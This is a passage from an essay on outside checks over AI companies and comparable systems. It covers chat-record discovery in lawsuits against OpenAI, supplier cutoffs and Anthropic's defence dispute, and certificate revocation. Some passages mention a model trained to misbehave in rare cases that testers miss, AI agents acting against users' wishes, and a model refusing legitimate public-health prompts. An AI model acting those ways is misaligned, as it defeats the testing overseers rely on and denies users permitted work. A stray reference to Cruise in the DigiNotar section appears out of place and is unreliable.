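Privacy is OpenAI's best reason for holding chats back. People tell ChatGPT about their health, their marriages and their friends, and a company that gave such conversations to anyone who threatened to sue would not deserve its users' trust. The Stored Communications Act, a US law, also limits when a provider may disclose the contents of its users' messages. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that the act lets a provider give a dead user's emails to the people who legally represent him, but the provider did not have to, as an essay on veda.ng explains. Adams's executor doesn't even represent Soelberg. So OpenAI had a respectable case for refusing an informal request.

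The argument is weaker when a judge can control who reads the chats. Newspapers and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York wanted a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI offered to pick out the ones that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reported. Wang reasoned that conversations that didn't involve the plaintiffs' works could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence.

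Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that the newspapers argued their lawyers had worked under a confidentiality order for two years without giving cause for concern. OpenAI answered that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under such an order. Wang thought three safeguards were enough. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists them as a sample of 20 million chats instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and the confidentiality order.

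The second of these wouldn't work for Soelberg, since everybody knows whose chats they are. A court would instead have to limit who may read them and what they may repeat. But the estate has a much stronger need for the chats, because they are the alleged cause of a death. The New York plaintiffs wanted the conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, which wanted to keep the shooter's chats sealed. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected an argument based on the Stored Communications Act. She ordered the chats released to the public, except for some identifying information and any practical advice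 on weapons. Her order goes further than the Adams estate's earlier request, which was only to read the chats itself.

OpenAI's argument about context is sound, but it supports disclosure. If only the full chat record can show what ChatGPT did to Adam Raine, the same must hold for Soelberg. The argument also applies to the families, whose complaints quote the worst passages. Each side will choose extracts that suit it, and the other side can correct them only with the whole conversation.

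In American lawsuits, defendants normally search their own files and decide what is relevant, because they know the files best and handing over everything would be expensive and intrusive. But that practice suits a company's millions of emails better than one person's chats, where the meaning of a reply may depend on what the user wrote three weeks earlier. One user's history is also small enough to hand over whole. Privacy is better protected by restricting who reads the history than by letting the defendant choose the extract. If some of it is too private even for the opposing lawyers, a judge or a neutral lawyer appointed by the court can read it first.

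The terms of use help OpenAI even less. They may affect how a jury divides the blame, but the proof that a user broke them is in the chat record. If Adam's messages broke the rule on self-harm, the same messages show when OpenAI's software could have noticed. Soelberg's agreement to the terms could hardly bind his mother. The terms give users ownership of what they submit, but they give an executor no way to download it.

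### Discovery and preservation orders

American courts already provide an outside check on company-held records through discovery. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and testify under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. A company must also stop deleting relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A court can specify what the company must keep by issuing a preservation order.

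Through discovery, courts can make companies hand over material they would not volunteer. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs parts of its president's journal and another 88 million conversations that predated its filter against reproducing copyrighted texts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) noted that she had not yet decided whether to penalise the company.

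But the Times sued in December 2023 and waited more than two years for those conversations, and it had resources that few bereaved families have. OpenAI can also use discovery to ask parents for their child's medical history and private messages, and some families will drop a good claim to avoid handing these over. A court order also depends on the defendant to search properly, which Tesla failed to do in the Key Largo case.

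The most serious limit is that a court can't order a company to produce records it has already erased. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. The Raines sued about four months after their son's death, so any chat he had deleted would normally have been erased well before then.

In May 2025 the New York court in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the order included deleted and temporary chats. It covered ordinary consumer accounts but not those of large businesses, universities or customers whose contracts ruled out storage. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the demand an overreach that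 put users' privacy at risk on mere speculation. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

Soelberg died in August. If he had an ordinary account, anything he deleted that summer should have survived, because OpenAI was keeping deleted chats for a copyright lawsuit over newspaper articles. A family whose relative died a few months later would not have that protection. Even the copyright plaintiffs got only part of what OpenAI had kept, because the 20 million conversations excluded deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

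Lightcap's objection still deserves weight. Keeping everyone's deleted chats in case somebody sues is out of proportion to the few lawsuits it would serve, and it exposes people who deleted something for good reason. A narrower rule would require OpenAI to keep only conversations that its own safety software had flagged as a threat to life, for a fixed period and under seal. That would miss any danger the software overlooked, but those are the cases in which the company knew the least.

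Records may also become harder to read. In a post about the copyright dispute, OpenAI said it planned to encrypt messages on users' devices so that nobody else could read them, "even OpenAI". Automated systems would look for dangers and pass only serious ones to a small team of reviewers. The encryption would protect users from hackers, their own governments and OpenAI's staff. But if a user died and nobody could unlock the device, a court might find only the alerts, and the relatives would have to rely on the software's assessment of a conversation no one could read.

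OpenAI's assurances about who now reads users' chats are in dispute. Two users sued in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The allegation is unproven. If the plaintiffs prove it, OpenAI will find it harder to object to a few lawyers reading chats under a confidentiality order.

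### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, have more power than a family does because they can usually demand documents before they sue. In June 2026 a coalition of them asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported, and the company said it was cooperating. New York and California lead the inquiry, which covers OpenAI's data practices and its safeguards for children and vulnerable adults, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

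Florida had already sued OpenAI on 1 June, accusing it of deceptive practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeking to hold Altman personally liable. Even a state government began its case largely without inside knowledge of the company. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rests on personal knowledge only for OpenAI's public statements. Everything else, including what Altman knew and decided, is alleged "upon information and belief", which means the state believes it but can't yet prove it.

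Florida chose claims that suit that position. To show that OpenAI deceived consumers, it can compare the company's advertisements with how ChatGPT behaves, and it doesn't have to prove what caused any particular death. The internal records matter more when a case depends on what the company knew. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the company replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. To test whether OpenAI could have known, a court would need to see what the company's software had flagged.

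On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Although the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, they and Florida's case put many of the same questions before nine state courts, any of which could order OpenAI to disclose its files. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about AI agents that acted against their users' wishes. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

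The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida objects that ChatGPT saves what users tell it and that its memory of past conversations was on by default. So the states want OpenAI to store less about children, but bereaved parents need enough records to show what happened. A court could satisfy both by barring OpenAI from using the data for training or personalisation and requiring it to keep flagged conversations under seal.

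The parties may settle before any court gets that far. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that shortly before the October suits, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety on social media. A similar agreement with OpenAI could set rules on records sooner than a trial would, but it would leave the states' allegations about ChatGPT unproven.

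## Anthropic: a supplier's power to cut off its customers

Most companies that sell AI products rent the underlying model from a supplier, which can usually stop the service. The furniture maker in the false-invoice example needed its agent stopped sooner, but customers also worry that a supplier will, for reasons unrelated to safety, switch off a system they depend on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, cut off two other AI companies in 2025. In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic from defence work, partly because officials said it might cut off the military.

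### Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf made an AI coding tool, and many of its users chose Claude as the model. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had given Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was close to buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep what it had for lasting customers.

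Windsurf lost its access to Claude because of who might buy it, and Anthropic did not accuse it of misuse. Anthropic was also selling a competing product, Claude Code. The shortage of capacity may have been real, but only Anthropic knew how much it had. Windsurf kept some access through other companies that hosted Claude, and it let users enter API keys they had bought themselves. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed that July, the firm Cognition bought what was left of the company, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

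On 1 August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access too. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and the company said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, its next model. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. Neither company mentioned any advance notice.

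OpenAI, unlike Windsurf, had allegedly broken a rule. But Anthropic had written the rule, held the usage records and decided the case, and it made that decision within days of a rival's product launch. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, did not compete with Cruise when it suspended the company's permit.

### Four ways to switch off a model

How easily a supplier can cut off a customer depends on where the model runs. In a hosted service, the model runs on machines the supplier controls. The customer's software sends each request over the internet with a key, a secret code that identifies the account. The supplier's server checks the key and the account, passes the request to the model version the customer named, and returns the answer. The supplier can intervene at any of these steps.

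If the supplier closes a customer's account, its server rejects every request from that customer, usually within minutes. Cancelling one key stops only the software that uses it. The customer can also cancel keys, so a business that gives each agent its own key could halt its payment agent and leave the others running. Some keys expire on a fixed date, and the supplier can cut off a customer by not renewing them.

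When a supplier withdraws a model version, every customer's requests to it fail or go to a newer version that may behave differently. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That promise was little help to Windsurf, because Anthropic was taking capacity away from one customer while keeping the models on sale.

The supplier of a hosted service can also change or delete the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Customers may find a change hard to notice, because the service looks the same from outside. If the model runs on a customer's own machines, the supplier can't change or delete the weights unless the customer has given it remote access or runs software that installs updates automatically.

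In a customer-controlled cloud, the customer or its contractor runs a copy of the model on machines that the supplier can't access. The cloud company that owns the machines can still close the customer's account, so the customer may only have replaced dependence on the supplier with dependence on the cloud company. With downloadable weights, anyone can copy the files and run the model. The supplier can end a user's licence, but it has to find the user and go to court to enforce that.

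| Means of revocation | Hosted service | Customer-controlled cloud | Downloadable weights on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | The supplier | The cloud company | Nobody, because running the model requires no account |
| Cancelling a key or letting it expire | The supplier or the customer | The customer, for its own users | The customer, if it has set up keys |
| Withdrawing a model version | The supplier, for all customers at once | The customer; the supplier can only stop offering new versions | The customer; the supplier can only stop publishing the files |
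| Changing or deleting weights | The supplier | The customer or its contractor | Whoever holds the copy |

### The Department of War's ultimatum

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, ran Claude on systems that it and its contractors controlled. The fullest account of its dispute with Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave the public but still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

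In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal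 designation on 3 March under two laws.

Anthropic's government customers then began cutting it off. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal government's staffing, blocked Claude at once. The Department of War called Anthropic too dangerous to keep but still depended on it, and gave its own units up to 180 days to remove Claude. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

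### What Anthropic could and could not do

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had also been negotiating the contract, made the case for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour during a military operation if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. The department would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

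Michael had two incidents in mind. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and the contractor as Palantir. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

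Anthropic answered that it could not do what Michael feared. Its executives testified that the company's role ended when it handed the model to the department or a contractor, and that it could not then "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users typed. To change the model, Anthropic had to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies tested before the department installed it. Claude Gov included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't intervene.

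These were statements by an interested party, but the department was well placed to refute them because it and its contractors ran the systems. They offered no evidence of a remote connection. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. By 24 March Michael was discussing only the risk from new versions, and the government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

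The worry about new versions is more substantial. A supplier could train a model to behave badly in rare circumstances that testers' sample prompts might never trigger. Training can also limit a model without any bad intent. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the department tested each version on the kinds of tasks it had in mind and decided when to install it. It gave the California court no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

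### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

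The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement in wartime. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude on defence contracts.

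On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, explains that the ruling depended heavily on these two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive, so although the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", it held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

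Anthropic had told the judges that it had no "kill switch". They replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny reported. This describes the customer's position fairly, because although a customer can keep its copy for ever, an old model becomes less useful as rivals' and enemies' systems improve, and only the supplier can provide the next version of Claude. But this dependence builds up over months, which gives the customer time to find another supplier, whereas Michael had warned of a shutdown in the middle of a battle.

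Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the same words as covering deliberate, deceptive sabotage, and wrote that Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's reading also gives suppliers less reason to design systems without remote access for themselves, if they expect to lose either way. Anthropic had given up remote access to its model, which is about the most reassuring thing a supplier can do for a customer, and still lost in the D.C. Circuit.

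The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, makes a reasonable point about accountability. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argued that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic largely accepts the premise. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and objects only to the use of a law against saboteurs. The department could have bought another model through ordinary procurement without declaring Anthropic a danger to the country.

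Anthropic has so far won under one law and remains excluded under the other, but the dispute continues. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360 (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). After Lin's ruling in August, Axios reported that the government was likely to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

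### The cost of having no switch

The arrangement that protected the department from Anthropic also prevents Anthropic from intervening directly in an emergency. Suppose the company found that one version of Claude Gov gave wrong coordinates when reading a certain map format. It could stop that version in its own hosted service within minutes, but on the department's systems it could only report the flaw and rely on officials there to act. If the same model were available for download, Anthropic wouldn't know whom to warn.

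Anthropic also can't tell whether the department keeps to the two restrictions. Lin's order describes them as purely contractual, since the company can't enforce them technically or directly see how the department uses the model. If officials used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably learn of it from a journalist. The risk scores that Claude Gov records might help detect violations, but only if the department let somebody independent read them. An inspector with a security clearance could do so without giving Anthropic access to the prompts or the power to shut off the model.

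Anthropic could stop a dangerous model that it hosts with the same controls it used to restrict Windsurf's access. A technical system can't easily tell a good reason for using these controls from a bad one, so customers need rules about who may use them, when, and on what grounds.

### Notice, appeal, escrow and a second approval

The least burdensome protection is advance notice. A contract can let the supplier cut off a model immediately if the model is dangerous but require notice if the reason is commercial. Windsurf had less than five days, while the Department of War allowed its own units up to 180, which roughly indicates how long a large customer needs. A long notice period hurts a supplier whose customer is using the model to build a rival, as Anthropic alleged of OpenAI. In that case, the supplier could block the disputed use and leave the rest open. Suppliers would also be tempted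 to call a commercial decision an emergency, so the contract should require them to state the danger in writing when they act and to compensate the customer for its losses if there was no danger.

Customers also need somewhere to appeal, preferably before the cutoff. Lin found that the department had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works and that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if asked. The department gave Anthropic its supporting materials only on 19 March, more than two weeks after the designation. Anthropic then took its objections to Hegseth, who had already called the decision "final" and rejected them on 3 June. The D.C. Circuit thought this late hearing was sufficient. A customer that can appeal only to its supplier's managers is in much the same position as Anthropic was. An outside arbitrator would be fairer but would need the power to restore service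 within days, since a small company may not survive a long case.

Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the model and releases it to the customer in defined circumstances, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or a wrongful cutoff. Businesses have long used escrow for the source code of software they depend on, but it suits AI models less well. The weights are among a supplier's most valuable secrets, the customer needs expensive machines to run them, and the copy goes out of date, which was the D.C. Circuit's objection. The agreement must also forbid release when the supplier has withdrawn the model because it is dangerous, and someone other than the supplier has to decide whether the model is dangerous. Escrow therefore makes most sense for a government or a large bank that could run the model itself for the months it takes to replace it.

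Under two-party approval, neither side can act alone. Upgrades already worked this way, because Anthropic had to supply each new version and the department had to test and approve it. The real-time call that Michael described would have applied the same principle to uses of the model, and he objected that it would give Anthropic a role in military decisions. Requiring the customer's consent to a shutdown would not raise that objection, but it would let a customer that profits from a dangerous system keep it running.

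A workable compromise for hosted services would let either the supplier or the customer pause the model for a day, and require both sides or an arbitrator to agree to a longer pause. Even a day would be too long for troops in the middle of an operation. A military customer will therefore want sole power to switch the model off. If it gets that power, it should accept a duty to act on the supplier's safety warnings and record what it did about each one.

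## Website certificates: separate bodies issue, log and revoke

Anthropic could cut off Windsurf on its own because it issued the credentials, kept the usage records and ran the servers. On the web, different organisations do these jobs for the certificates that prove a site's identity. Certificate authorities issue the certificates, public logs record them, and browser makers can stop accepting an authority's certificates altogether. The first log started in 2013, so there is a long record of what happens when an authority makes a mistake and doesn't want to fix it.

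A certificate is a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a domain name. When someone opens their bank's website, the browser checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the site holds the matching key. Without this check, anyone who controlled the network could pose as the bank. Before signing, the authority must confirm that the applicant controls the domain, often by asking the applicant to add a random code to the domain's public settings. Nearly any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site, so even if a bank chooses its authority carefully, a less careful one could issue a certificate for the bank's domain to an impostor.

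An authority that finds a bad certificate must revoke it by marking its serial number as invalid where browsers can look it up. The industry's rules, the Baseline Requirements, allow 24 hours if the domain check was unreliable and five days for many lesser faults. The authorities and browser makers write these rules together in the CA/Browser Forum.

A certificate authority has a commercial reason to revoke certificates slowly. Site owners pay it, while the visitors who rely on its certificates pay nothing and rarely know its name. Revoking a certificate can take a customer's site offline until somebody installs a replacement, and the customer can buy the next one from a more lenient competitor.

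### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. On 19 July a routine check found 128 certificates that the company had never meant to issue, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011). DigiNotar revoked them, found another 129 the next day, and had revoked 75 more by 27 July. It kept the breach secret (Bits of Freedom, 2011, *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns*).

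DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites that the intruder had created on 10 July. From early August, somebody used it to intercept Google traffic in Iran, and could have read people's Gmail and copied the cookies that kept them logged in. Before the company revoked the certificate on 29 August, its server received requests about it from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them Iranian. An Iranian user had raised the alarm by posting on a Google forum that the Chrome browser was warning about the certificate. Chrome detected the problem because it had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's own sites, a protection few other sites had.

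DigiNotar's records were too incomplete to show how much damage the intruder had done. They did not include the serial number of the Google certificate, and someone had deleted parts of the logs on several servers. Prins, whose firm Fox-IT investigated the breach, counted 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. The server that browsers consulted about revocation normally returned "good" for serial numbers it had no record of. On 1 September DigiNotar reset it to return "revoked" instead.

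Browser makers and the Dutch government then stopped trusting any of DigiNotar's certificates. The company went bankrupt that month, as iTnews reported in *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Fox-IT wrote its first report for DigiNotar, but the Dutch interior ministry commissioned the final one, *Black Tulip*, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), whereas Quinn Emanuel's client was Cruise throughout.

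Google could have recognised the false certificate at once if it had seen it. But it had no way to check which certificates DigiNotar had issued, because only DigiNotar kept a list, and that list was wrong.

### How a public log works

Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency to close this gap. An authority sends a near-final copy of each new certificate to public logs. Each log returns a signed time stamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day. The authority puts the time stamps into the certificate. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018, and Firefox began requiring them on desktop computers in 2025. An intruder can still make a false certificate, but it won't work in these browsers unless a log operator has committed to publishing it. The domain's real owner can check the logs for certificates that name the domain.

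The log must also be hard to rewrite. It relies on hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely. In a hash chain, the simplest tamper-evident log, each record contains the hash of the record before it, so changing an old record alters every hash that follows. Anyone who has kept the latest hash can then detect the change. But checking one old record against the latest hash means working through all the records after it, which is impractical with billions of certificates.

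A Merkle tree shortens the check by hashing the records in pairs, then the pairs of pairs, until one hash, called the root, is left. In a toy version that can be worked by hand, a log holds four certificates, numbered 13, 25, 31 and 48. The log hashes a certificate by multiplying its number by 7, adding 3 and keeping the last two digits. It hashes a pair by adding 3 times the left hash to 7 times the right hash and again keeping the last two digits. The right-hand column shows what happens if the log's owner later replaces certificate 31 with 32.

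| Step | Original log | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 13, 25, 31, 48 | 13, 25, **32**, 48 |
| Hash of each certificate | 94, 78, 20, 39 | 94, 78, **27**, 39 |
| Hash of each pair | 28, 33 | 28, **54** |
| Root | 15 | **62** |

The change to the third certificate alters its hash from 20 to 27, the hash of its pair from 33 to 54, and the root from 15 to 62. Because this example has only a hundred possible hashes, a cheat could easily find another certificate that also gave a root of 15. Real logs use a function called SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

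The log regularly publishes a signed root. In this example, it consists of "four entries, root 15", the time and the log's digital signature. If the log later signs a different root for the same four entries, anyone with both signed roots can prove that its operator cheated.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the log. For certificate 31, the log supplies two numbers, 39 and 28. A verifier hashes 31 to get 20, combines 20 with 39 to get 33, and combines 28 with 33 to get 15, which matches the signed root. A proof needs about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries and about 30 for a log of a billion.

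A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the log held just the first two certificates yesterday and had a root of 28. Today it supplies the number 33, which combines with 28 to give today's root of 15. This shows that yesterday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

A dishonest log operator could still keep two trees, each of which passes its own checks, and show Google the one without the false certificate. To prevent this, an outside party called a witness remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. If users accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator can't show them different histories unless the witnesses collude. Certificate Transparency began without witness signatures. Chrome instead requires time stamps from logs run by at least two different companies, and outsiders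 compare what the logs publish.

A public log, like an operator's signature on its own records, does not prove that the entries were true when they were recorded. The logs do not repeat the certificate authority's check of who controls the domain, so a correctly run log can still contain a false certificate. That certificate does harm until the domain's owner notices it, and many small businesses never check the logs.

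### Entrust

On 4 March 2024 Ryan Dickson, who works on the Google team that decides which certificate authorities Chrome trusts, told the authority Entrust that some of its certificates lacked a required link to its published practices. Entrust confirmed the mistake the next day but kept issuing certificates without the link. Its representative, van Brouwershaven (2024), wrote in *Entrust* that revoking the affected certificates would have an "unnecessary big impact" on its customers and on the web.

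Entrust had a case for not replacing the certificates. The missing link endangered nobody, a newer part of the rules advised leaving it out, and many of the affected customers were banks and governments that replaced certificates by hand. The company proposed to amend the older part of the rules, which required the link, but it could have restored the link while it waited for a vote. One participant in the discussion asked whether Entrust could replace 24,000 certificates in a day if thieves had stolen the keys. Replacing these certificates would have let the company practice for that emergency while nobody was at risk, but it declined. Another participant noted that other authorities had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days.

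The public logs kept Entrust from playing down the scale of the problem. Another participant searched them and posted a list of affected customers, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Delta Air Lines. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, put the total at about 26,668 certificates in *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). Entrust should have revoked them all within five days, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55%. Mozilla also listed earlier cases in which Entrust had revoked late and promised to improve.

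On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Chrome's cut-off was 11 November, Apple's was 15 November and Mozilla's was 30 November, according to a notice from DigiCert, a competing certificate authority. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, which gave customers time to switch to another authority.

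Google could enforce the cut-off because it used the time stamps in the public logs. An authority writes the issue date into its own certificates, so it could backdate them to escape a ban, but it can't backdate a time stamp signed by another company's log.

In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing and said the company was committed to improvement. By January 2025, Sectigo, a competitor, had bought Entrust's public certificate business. Entrust had been able to delay revoking individual certificates for months, but the browser makers ultimately decided whether it could remain a publicly trusted authority.

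### DigiCert and the court order

DigiCert's mistake that July was potentially more dangerous, and nobody could have found it in the logs. The company let customers prove control of a domain by creating a subdomain named with a random code. The rules require that name to start with an underscore, but one part of DigiCert's system had left it out since 2019. The underscore matters because some services let strangers create subdomains but can reserve names that begin with one. Without it, a stranger might have obtained a certificate for the service's own domain.

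An outside researcher began asking about the codes on 3 July 2024. In *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report, Rowley admits that staff kept asking for serial numbers instead of taking the questions seriously. DigiCert found the fault in a code review that began on 27 July. Its system hadn't properly recorded which codes had an underscore, so the company had to revoke all 83,267 certificates that might be affected, which belonged to 6,807 customers. A participant in the discussion searched for them in public certificate records and found all but 137.

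DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July and gave them 24 hours. One customer, Alegeus, a US company that runs payment systems for health benefits, sued the next day and asked a federal court in Utah to stop the revocation. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation*, a 2024 commentary, describes its reasons. Alegeus had to coordinate the change with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. Its main agreement with DigiCert stated that it was the entire agreement and did not mention revocation in any relevant place.

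The court granted a temporary restraining order, a ban that holds until a judge can hear the case properly. DigiCert received it at 19:01 UTC on 30 July, less than four hours before its deadline. At 19:52 it decided to delay the revocation for everyone, by up to five days in total, although it later said the order covered only one certificate.

A second incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), and the discussion under it explain how the delay spread. DigiCert had already spent hours talking to browser makers about hospitals, telecoms networks and other critical services that could not replace their certificates in time. Once it allowed exceptions, customers began claiming them in large numbers. By 1 August its staff could no longer separate the urgent claims from those based only on inconvenience, so they postponed revocation for all customers who had not finished replacing their certificates.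 They completed the revocation on 3 August, though the machines could have done it in about an hour and a half.

Alegeus's certificate probably posed little risk by itself. A reader of the commentary on the lawsuit pointed out that the company had plainly authorised the certificate, since it was suing to keep it. But DigiCert couldn't examine 83,267 cases individually in a day. In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, a discussion begun by Ladd (2024), Matt Palmer compared a faulty certificate to a dangerous driver's licence, which is taken away before the driver causes an accident. He put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the certificate. Revocation is the right default for a large batch, but it works only if customers can replace certificates quickly, and DigiCert found that most of them still replaced them by hand.

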